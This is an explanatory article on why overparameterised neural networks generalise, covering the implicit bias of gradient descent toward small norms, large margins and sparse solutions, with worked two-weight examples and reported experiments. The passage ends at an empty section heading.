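# Implicit bias of gradient descent as an explanation for generalisation: step size, optimiser, depth and parameter count

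## Why networks that could memorise still generalise, and what implicit bias means

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of the solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even though the training objective doesn't penalise the others. The idea matters most for neural networks, which often have many more parameters than training examples. Such a network can fit its training data in countless ways, many of which predict new data badly, yet in practice networks tend to predict new data well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, suggest that training algorithms induce a bias that "breaks the equivalence" among all the models that fit. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, prefers the term implicit regularisation, partly because "implicit bias" already has a meaning in social science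 and sounds like a fault, when the effect is often welcome.

### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as θ. An input, such as the pixels of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer. The overall arrangement is called the architecture.

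Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the ingredients of training are all in plain view: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a rule for updating the weights. The objective is usually a loss L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. For numerical targets a common choice is the squared error. For classes it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one update:

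θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t))

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose a single weight w has loss (w − 3)², whose gradient is 2(w − 3). At w = 0 the gradient is −6, so with η = 0.1 the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the second step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. As η shrinks to zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which theorists often study because it is easier to analyse. Practitioners usually run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small set of examples called a mini-batch.

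Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source held back from training. Generalisation means low test error. A network interpolates when its training error is zero, and it is overparameterised when it has enough parameters that many different settings of them interpolate.

### Networks that fit random labels

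Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem vivid with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a class drawn at random. The training images then carry no information about their labels, so no method can be expected to beat 10% accuracy on the test images. They trained standard networks on these random labels exactly as they had on the true ones, with the same step sizes. The table gives their results without any explicit regulariser (a device added to discourage overfitting). The first two networks are image networks that scan small patches. The last two are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

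| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on the test images, where chance is 0.1%. Convolutional networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when Gaussian noise replaced the pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily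 to 90% as the share of corrupted labels increased. So a network can learn the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

Explicit regularisers help networks generalise, but they are not the main reason networks do so. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, removing regularisation reduced accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though 59.80% is still about 600 times chance. Architecture made a bigger difference than regularisation on CIFAR-10. The small Inception network and the three-layer MLP have nearly the same number of parameters and both interpolate the true labels, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points.

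### Why capacity says little about test error

Arguments in learning theory had usually started from the model class, the set of all functions that an architecture can represent. The standard argument, uniform convergence, bounds the largest gap between test error and training error for any function in the class. If this gap is small, the trained network's gap is small too, whichever function training reached. The argument works only when the class is limited enough, and there are standard measures of how limited a class is.

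One is Rademacher complexity. Give each of n inputs a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the signs, and average over many draws:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

For outputs between −1 and 1, a class that can match every pattern of signs scores 1, the maximum. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this quantity directly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must be about 1 for their networks, which makes the resulting bound trivial. The VC dimension, the largest number of points on which a class can produce every pattern of two labels, doesn't give a useful bound either. According to *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017), it grows for ReLU networks roughly as depth times the number of parameters. For the networks in the table, that product is in the millions,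 compared with 50,000 examples.

Memorising takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any n distinct inputs of dimension d to any output values. They choose a direction in input space along which all n inputs have different positions, which takes d weights. They then sort the inputs by position and give each one a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below it. The first input activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on. They can therefore set the n output weights in order, each correcting the output for one more input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 this comes to roughly 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

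A bound computed from the function class does not depend on the labels, which is a problem for the theory. With the same architecture, size and training procedure, the small Inception network has a test error of about 14% after training on true labels and about 90% after training on random ones. A bound that covers both cases must therefore allow a test error of about 90%, even for the network trained on true labels.

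Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects that this discredits only some kinds of bound, and that others, also decades old, cope perfectly well. Fix, before seeing any data, a weighting P over functions. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

This bound depends on the prior weight of the function that training found, not on the size of the class. Suppose P halves with each extra bit needed to describe a function. For 50,000 examples, an interpolating network that compresses to 8,000 bits is then guaranteed an error of at most about 24%. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives a number above 1 and so guarantees nothing. This kind of bound therefore separates the two cases. Wilson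 cites one that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

This is a good answer to the claim that no theory can accommodate the random-label result, but it does not explain why training ends at a compressible function when incompressible ones fit the training data equally well. Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear how a good function is selected from such an enormous class.

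Knowing which functions gradient descent selects does not guarantee a useful uniform convergence bound either. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed examples, including a plain linear classifier, in which they considered only the functions that gradient descent actually outputs. All of these functions had test error below some small ε, yet the tightest uniform convergence bound on the set was at least 1 − ε. A bound this large means that, for a typical training sample, the set contains a classifier that gets nearly the whole sample wrong despite its low test error. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to decision boundaries that are simple at large scale but have microscopic irregularities. Implicit bias may therefore help a network generalise even when uniform convergence cannot provide a useful bound.

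### The search for an implicit bias

Researchers suspected even before the random-label experiments that training itself selects among the networks that fit the data. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied only the number of hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as more units were added, though they should have caused overfitting if the number of weights were what limited the network. This was an early observation of what later work called double descent.

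To test whether larger networks did better simply because they could better represent the true rule, the researchers trained a very small network (four hidden units for MNIST) and changed every label in the dataset to match its predictions. Four units could then represent the rule exactly, so larger networks no longer had that advantage. Test error still fell as network size increased past the point of interpolation, even after the researchers randomised 5% of the labels.

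Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the optimisation was leading to solutions of low complexity, by some measure that nobody had yet identified. They guessed that it was a norm, which measures the size of the weights, by analogy with matrix factorisation, where limiting the norm of the factors often works better than limiting their number. This would also explain why extra units help, because a bigger network may contain a fitting solution with a smaller norm. They also assumed that for large networks the vast majority of interpolating solutions "would horribly overfit". Wilson disputes this assumption. He argues that solutions that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't, and cites experiments that find good solutions by random sampling.

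*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) frames the search for implicit bias as finding a function R(θ) such that, whenever training reaches zero loss, it arrives at the zero-loss solution with the smallest R.

### Two weights and one example

A model with two weights is enough to show what is at stake. Let the prediction be w1·x1 + w2·x2, and let the training data be a single example, x = (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair of weights with

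w1 + 2·w2 = 5

fits it exactly. These pairs form a line in the plane. The loss is zero and the gradient vanishes all along it, so gradient descent stops wherever it meets the line. The table lists four of the solutions with three norms: l1, the sum of the absolute values; l2, the ordinary length; and l-infinity, the largest absolute value. The last column gives the prediction for a new input, (2, 1).

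| Solution (w1, w2) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The point (0, 2.5) has the smallest l1 norm on the line, (1, 2) has the smallest l2 norm, and (5/3, 5/3) has the smallest l-infinity norm. The solution (5, 0) is the largest of the four in all three norms. A preference for "small weights" therefore depends on the norm, and different norms lead to different predictions on new inputs.

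Which solution is best depends on the rule that generated the data. If the true rule is target = x1 + 2·x2, then (1, 2) predicts perfectly. If it is target = 5·x1, only (5, 0) does, and a procedure that consistently picks a solution with a small norm will get it wrong under any of the three norms.

### What an explanation has to satisfy

A source of bias, whether the optimiser, the step size or the architecture, explains generalisation only if it selects a definable kind of solution, solutions of that kind predict well on the data in question, and removing the source makes generalisation worse.

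The function R in the definition has to be one that can be written down before training, such as a norm. Otherwise, for any solution that training reaches, someone could invent an R that is smallest there, which would explain nothing.

Good prediction depends on the data as much as on the training. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues require that, for any proposed measure of complexity, optimisation must favour networks of low complexity and such networks must be able to capture real data. Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no single learning strategy generalises on completely arbitrary data, so whatever training selects must suit something that images, text and other natural data have in common. The random-label runs show this most clearly. They used the same optimiser, step size and architecture as ordinary training, so any bias these create was also present,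 yet test accuracy was 10%.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starting weights on the true CIFAR-10 labels, and 20 more on one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with each other on test images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on test images became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Attri and Guth interpret this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise. The results also fit a weaker interpretation, that training may favour the same kind of solution from any starting weights, but with random labels those weights determine which solution of that kind it reaches.

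A trained network's norm also depends on the labels. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained networks to zero error on subsets of CIFAR-10, using either true or random labels. They rescaled four norms by the margin (here, how far the correct class's score exceeds the best wrong one), and all four were larger for the networks trained on random labels. The difference widened as the training set grew. But a smaller norm does not always go with a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel model, a linear method, on MNIST and computed the solution with the smallest l2 norm that fits the training data exactly. Its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

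Removal is the most practical of the three conditions to test, and explicit regularisation provides an example. Weight decay and random cropping push training towards particular solutions, which predict somewhat better. But the small Inception network still reaches 85.75% accuracy without either, so they cannot be the main reason it generalises. This inference is less secure when two sources favour similar solutions, because either may make up for the loss of the other.

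## What plain gradient descent selects: small norms and large margins

The simplest candidate source of implicit bias is gradient descent itself, with small steps and each gradient computed on the whole training set (full-batch). Other sources add to this baseline or change it. For linear models, theorists can prove exactly which solution this form of gradient descent selects.

### Least norm in linear regression

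Take a linear model with prediction w·x and n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The gradient of the squared error is

∇L(w) = (2/n)·Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

Each term is a number times an input, so every update adds a weighted sum of the inputs. If the weights start at zero, they always remain such a sum. (The set of all these sums is the span of the data.) Suppose training converges to a solution ŵ that fits every example, and let v be any other solution that fits. Both make the same predictions on the training inputs, so v − ŵ is perpendicular to every input. It is therefore also perpendicular to ŵ, which is a sum of inputs, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

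‖v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v − ŵ‖²

So v is longer than ŵ, and gradient descent has reached the fitting solution with the smallest l2 norm.

In the two-weight example, the only training input is (1, 2), so weights that start at zero can move only along the line (c, 2c). With a step size of 0.05, they go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2), where this line meets w1 + 2·w2 = 5. From any other starting point, the weights also move only parallel to (1, 2), so they approach the fitting solution closest to where they started. Training from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), which predicts 7.6 for the new input (2, 1), whereas (1, 2) predicts 4.

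The proof assumes nothing about the step size except that training converges. Sutherland states a version for any method whose updates are combinations of past gradients, which includes gradient descent with momentum. Mini-batch gradients also lie in the span of the data. So in linear regression, neither the step size nor mini-batch noise can change which fitting solution training reaches, and any effect they have in neural networks comes from something linear regression lacks.

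Suppose the targets come without noise from true weights w*. Gradient descent recovers the part of w* that lies in the span of the training inputs and leaves the perpendicular part at zero, because that part doesn't affect any training target. The weights (1, 2) fail when the true rule is target = 5·x1 because the true weights (5, 0) are the sum of (1, 2) and a perpendicular part, (4, −2), which gradient descent leaves at zero. Leaving it out causes little error when new inputs point mostly in directions that the training inputs cover.

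### Largest margin in linear classification

Classification with the logistic loss works differently when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. In this case, no finite weights minimise the loss. Let the labels be yᵢ = ±1 and call sᵢ = yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) the score of example i, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−sᵢ)). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out what gradient descent does with this loss on separable data in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

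The weights grow without limit. Doubling weights that separate the data doubles every score and lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. If u is any set of weights that separates the data, every example contributes a negative amount to the dot product of u with the gradient, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. Gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if the weights go to infinity. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, w/‖w‖.

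Once the scores are large, example i contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−sᵢ). Suppose two inputs of equal length lie at distances 1 and 2 from the decision boundary. When the weights have norm 5, the nearer input contributes about 148 times as much as the farther one. At norm 10, the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, have any influence. The weights then point along a sum of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient.

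A direction of this kind has the largest possible margin. Rescale it so that every support vector has a score of exactly 1, and write the result as ŵ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ is zero for all the other examples. Let v be any weights that give every example a score of at least 1. Then

v·ŵ = Σ αᵢ·yᵢ(v·xᵢ) ≥ Σ αᵢ = ‖ŵ‖²

Because v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖·‖ŵ‖, v is at least as long as ŵ. So ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Rescaled to length 1, ŵ also maximises the distance from the boundary to the closest example. This is the solution a hard-margin support vector machine computes.

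This sketch takes for granted that the direction settles down. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does, with

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The limit is the same for every starting point and every sufficiently small step size. It does depend on the loss having an exponential tail, as the logistic loss and cross-entropy do. With losses that fall off only polynomially, the direction does not converge to the largest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the parallel with regression: there the smallest norm singles out one of infinitely many fitting solutions, and here the largest margin does.

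### How slowly the direction converges

The factor log t makes convergence extremely slow, as the two-weight example shows. The label +1 now replaces the target 5, and gradient flow starts at (3, 0) on the exponential loss e^(−s), which is nearly the same as the logistic loss when scores are large. The weights again move only along (1, 2), which is also the largest-margin direction, where w2/w1 = 2.

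| Time | Weights | w2/w1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 592 | (4, 2) | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| 88,500 | (5, 4) | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 × 10²² | (13, 20) | 1.54 | 10⁻²³ |

The distance to the largest-margin direction generally shrinks like 1/log t, much more slowly than the loss, which shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can help even when the loss is already tiny. To illustrate, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and tracked its performance on held-out images.

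| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The held-out loss more than doubled while the held-out error fell. According to the theory, this happens because the network becomes more confident about every image as its weights grow, which raises the loss on the images it gets wrong. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have been too early.

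The table is weaker evidence that margin growth improves accuracy. Almost all of the improvement came before epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. Over the next 3,600 epochs the error fell by only 0.2 points. The theorem also applies only to linear models, so it doesn't cover this network.

### Homogeneous networks

The argument extends to many neural networks because their outputs also scale with their weights. A network Φ is homogeneous of order L if, for every c > 0,

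Φ(cθ; x) = c^L·Φ(θ; x)

ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), and L is then the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its outputs by 8 and leaves its classifications unchanged. To compare margins between different directions, one divides out this growth:

γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ·Φ(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, followed gradient flow from the point where the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. They defined a smoothed version of γ, with the logarithm of 1/loss in place of the minimum, and proved that it never decreases from then on. Each movement partly lengthens the weight vector and partly turns it. The lengthening can't reduce the smoothed margin, and the turning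 increases it by lowering the loss without adding to the norm. As the weights grow, the gap between the smoothed margin and γ shrinks to zero.

Lyu and Li also show that any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. These conditions guarantee the largest margin for linear models, but for networks in general the direction may be only a local maximum of the margin, or even a saddle point.

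Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two hidden units and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose that initially one unit is active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the other is active on neither. The inactive unit receives no gradient and never changes. The active unit must fit both inputs alone, so it converges to the direction (0, 2) with output weight 2, for a squared norm of 8. If each unit handled one input, the network could produce the same scores with a squared norm of about 3.9, so its margin would be about twice as large. Widening the angle between the two inputs can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

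Only about 6 in 1,000 Gaussian starting weights meet the conditions of this example, so it doesn't show that failure is typical. Vardi and colleagues also prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the largest margin. Sutherland expects gradient descent on homogeneous networks to "usually" find at least a local maximum of the margin, but no general theorem guarantees it.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

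Many modern networks are not homogeneous. Residual connections, for example, add a layer's input to its output, and the two scale differently as the weights grow. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the result to nearly homogeneous networks. When the weights of such a network are large, a term of some order M dominates its output because the other terms grow more slowly. For example, if doubling the weights doubles one term and quadruples the other, their sum is nearly homogeneous of order 2.

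The remaining terms could invalidate the argument early in training, so Cai and colleagues require the loss to fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous. After that, the normalised margin rises almost steadily, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges. With a further smoothness condition, the limiting direction is first-order optimal for the margin of the dominant term. The result covers smooth activation functions such as GELU and residual networks without batch normalisation. It doesn't cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it excludes the standard transformers used in today's large language models. It also leaves open whether the margin is the largest possible, or even locally the largest.

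### From margin to test error

A large margin is useful only if it leads to low test error. For linear classifiers a classical bound makes the connection. Let the weights have length 1, let R be the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and choose a margin ρ before seeing the data. If every training example has a margin of at least ρ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ 2R/(ρ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

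Choosing ρ after seeing the data roughly doubles the first term. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound can be useful even when there are far more weights than examples. It depends on the margin relative to the size of the inputs. With 50,000 examples and a margin of R/10, the bound guarantees a test error below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. With a margin of R/100, the guarantee is only about 90%, which is useless for two classes because guessing has an error of 50%.

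Even when gradient descent finds the largest possible margin, the bound may give no guarantee. Suppose the n inputs are perpendicular to one another and all have length R. Then every labelling, even a random one, is separable with a largest margin of R/√n, so the first term of the bound is always 2. The largest margin explains good prediction only when the data allow it to be much bigger than R/√n.

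*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives a bound for linear classifiers that is asymptotically tight in the margin and the number of examples, so for some data distributions no stronger guarantee is possible from these quantities. Vardi notes that margin bounds also exist for neural networks, but that it is unclear how tight they are or whether the number of examples they require is realistic.

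The largest-margin solution can itself generalise poorly. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classification with noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as examples. The training data are then separable even though the population is not, and a classifier that fits every training example must also fit the noise. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, stopping gradient descent at a well-chosen time gave a test error close to the best achievable, and the error rose as training continued towards fitting every example.

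Wu and colleagues prove that, for a class of such problems, every interpolating classifier has an error at least a constant times 1/√(log n) above the lowest achievable. Halving this bound from its value at 1,000 examples takes 10¹² examples. Gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error, but if training continues indefinitely, the test loss goes to infinity. The stopping time in their proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Whether the largest-margin solution predicts well depends on the data, and Wu and colleagues cite several noisy problems where it does.

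### Conditions that practical training does not meet

The theorems describe a limit that real training does not approach. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, more than six times as large, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent.

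This matters less for linear models than it might seem. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that the classifier generalises well long before its direction converges, because it already has a large enough margin on enough of the training data. Wu and colleagues show that for convex losses and small steps, gradient descent from zero stays close to explicit l2 regularisation throughout training. The weights at step t are within 45° of the solution given by an l2 penalty of strength 1/(ηt). Neither result covers deep networks.

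Assuming small steps is another idealisation. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li prove their result only for gradient flow, and their version for discrete steps requires smoother activation functions. Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, note that practitioners often use larger steps than the convergence theory permits, and that the loss then oscillates as it falls to zero. Cai and colleagues' result holds for any fixed step size, but only once the loss is small enough for that step size.

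Changing the optimiser or the loss also changes the result. Sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, favours a large l-infinity margin on linear models, according to work that *Watch Your Step* (2026) reviews. The paper also cites an impossibility result by Vardi and Shamir for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on the squared error, so the least-norm theorem has no simple counterpart for these networks.

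For networks, the margin theorems apply only after the network has fitted the training set. In the CIFAR-10 run, the held-out error had nearly reached its final value by then, so whatever made that network generalise had mostly happened earlier. The starting weights still matter in that earlier phase. Vardi describes simple multilayer linear networks in which, if training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, the scale of the starting weights determines which norm the solution minimises.

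## Depth and starting scale: sparse and low-rank solutions

Adding layers to a linear model leaves the set of functions it can represent unchanged, but it alters how gradient descent moves among them, and so which of the solutions that fit the training data it reaches. The size of this effect depends on how large the starting weights are.

### A linear model with two layers

The simplest case is the diagonal linear network, in which each input number passes through its own hidden units and no unit mixes inputs. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a version in which the effective weight on input i is

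wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same value α, the starting scale. The effective weights therefore start at zero whatever α is.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢ·gᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢ·gᵢ

So uᵢ and vᵢ each change in proportion to their own size. One grows by the same factor as the other shrinks, which keeps uᵢ·vᵢ equal to α². The effective weight then changes at the rate

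dwᵢ/dt = −4gᵢ·(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) = −4gᵢ·√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴)

In an ordinary linear model the rate would be −gᵢ, so the square root acts like a separate step size for each weight. When α = 0.01, a weight of 1 moves about 5,000 times as fast as a weight near zero with the same gradient. When α = 10, the two move at almost the same speed. Training with a large α therefore behaves like ordinary linear regression and leads to the least-l2 solution. With a small α, weights grow faster as they get larger, so a weight that gets ahead can fit the data before the others have grown much.

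The equations have the exact solution wᵢ = 2α²·sinh(zᵢ), where z is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and to e^z/2 when z is large. In the two-weight example, the only input is (1, 2), so z = (c, 2c), and c grows until w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5.

| Starting scale α | Solution (w1, w2) | l1 norm | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
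| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 3.89 |
| 0.1 | (0.15, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.73 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.52 |

As α shrinks, training approaches the least-l1 solution, (0, 2.5), which uses only one of the two inputs.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that, if training fits the data, it reaches the fitting solution that minimises

Q(w) = Σ α²·q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The proof resembles the one for linear regression, except that the values arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²), rather than the weights, form a weighted sum of the training inputs. These values are also the gradient of Q, so w minimises Q. When the weights are small compared with α², q(z) is about z²/4, so minimising Q means minimising the l2 norm. When they are large, q(z) is about |z|·log|z|, and Q, suitably rescaled, approaches the l1 norm.

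If the uᵢ and vᵢ start at different sizes for different inputs, the large-start solution minimises a weighted l2 norm instead, but the small-start limit still minimises the l1 norm.

### How small the start has to be

Gradient descent comes close to the least-l2 solution when α is moderately large, but it may need an exponentially small α to come close to the least-l1 solution. The two-weight example is an easy case because one input number is twice the other. For small α, the weight on the smaller input ends near 1.58α. If the input were (1.8, 2), that weight would shrink only as α^0.2, so making α 10,000 times smaller would reduce it by a factor of about six.

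Adding a third layer, so that wᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, makes the l1 limit much easier to approach. Suppose u² in the two-layer network and u³ in the three-layer network both start at 0.01. On the original two-weight example, w1 ends at 0.155 with two layers and 0.048 with three. If both start at 0.0001, w1 ends at 0.016 with two layers and 0.0007 with three. Woodworth and colleagues show that with three or more layers, α only needs to be polynomially small.

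Adding layers beyond two doesn't change the limit, which is still the l1 norm. Explicitly penalising the squared weights of a D-layer diagonal network would instead minimise Σ|wᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparse solutions more strongly as D grows. The implicit bias of depth therefore differs from the effect of weight decay.

A sparse solution predicts well when the true rule is sparse. If the rule uses r of d inputs and the inputs are random, the least-l1 solution needs on the order of r·log d examples, whereas the least-l2 solution needs on the order of d. For a rule that uses 5 of 10,000 inputs, r·log d is about 46. But if the true rule in the two-weight example is x1 + 2·x2, the large start is the better choice. A very small start also slows training, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero and it takes a long time to move away from that point.

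### Weights that barely move and weights that learn features

The two ends of the table correspond to two regimes of training that also exist in non-linear networks. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(θ₀; x)

If the weights barely move, this approximation holds throughout training. The network then behaves like linear regression with the fixed features ∇f(θ₀; x) in place of the input x, and training reaches the fitting solution closest to the starting weights. This is called the lazy regime, or the kernel regime after the kernel ∇f(θ₀; x)·∇f(θ₀; x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. The architecture and starting weights determine this kernel before any labels are used. In the rich regime, also called the feature-learning regime, the weights move enough to change the features, so the kernel adapts to the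 data.

Large starting weights lead to the kernel regime because they change little relative to their size. In a homogeneous network of order D, multiplying the starting weights by α multiplies the gradient of the output by α^(D−1). If the outputs start at zero, fitting the labels requires a fixed change in output, so the weights have to move by only about 1/α^(D−1), or about 1/α^D of their size.

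Early work, including that of Jacot and colleagues, linked the kernel regime to very wide networks. Woodworth and colleagues credit Chizat and colleagues with identifying that the starting scale controls the regime. Width still matters, because each unit moves less when there are more of them. For a matrix written as a product U·Vᵀ with k hidden units, whose starting weights have variance α², the regime changes at about α²·k = 1. With a million hidden units and α² = 10⁻⁵, α²·k is 10, which is on the kernel side of this threshold even though the entries of the product start at only about 0.01.

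Woodworth and colleagues tested this by training such a model on 60 of the 100 entries of a rank-one 10 × 10 matrix. Well below the threshold, training recovered the other 40 entries, but well above it, training left them at their random starting values.

They also varied the starting scale in a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, choosing the best step size for each scale. Every network fitted the training set perfectly. Test error was about 1.4% when the starting weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4% when they were 50 or more times the standard size. Training only the output layer, with random hidden units, gave 2.7%. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In all these experiments, the standard starting scale was close to the edge of the kernel regime.

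This is direct evidence that starting scale affects generalisation, since the architecture and data stayed the same. It also limits how much feature learning can explain generalisation on MNIST, because a network that starts from very large weights still classifies 97.6% of test images correctly.

The regimes are easiest to see in a ReLU network with a single input number. When the starting weights were small, the trained network joined the data points with nearly straight lines. Large starting weights gave smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative sizes of the two layers' starting weights. Likewise, in the diagonal network, the relative sizes matter when the starting weights are large but not in the limit of small starting weights.

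### Why the wiring matters

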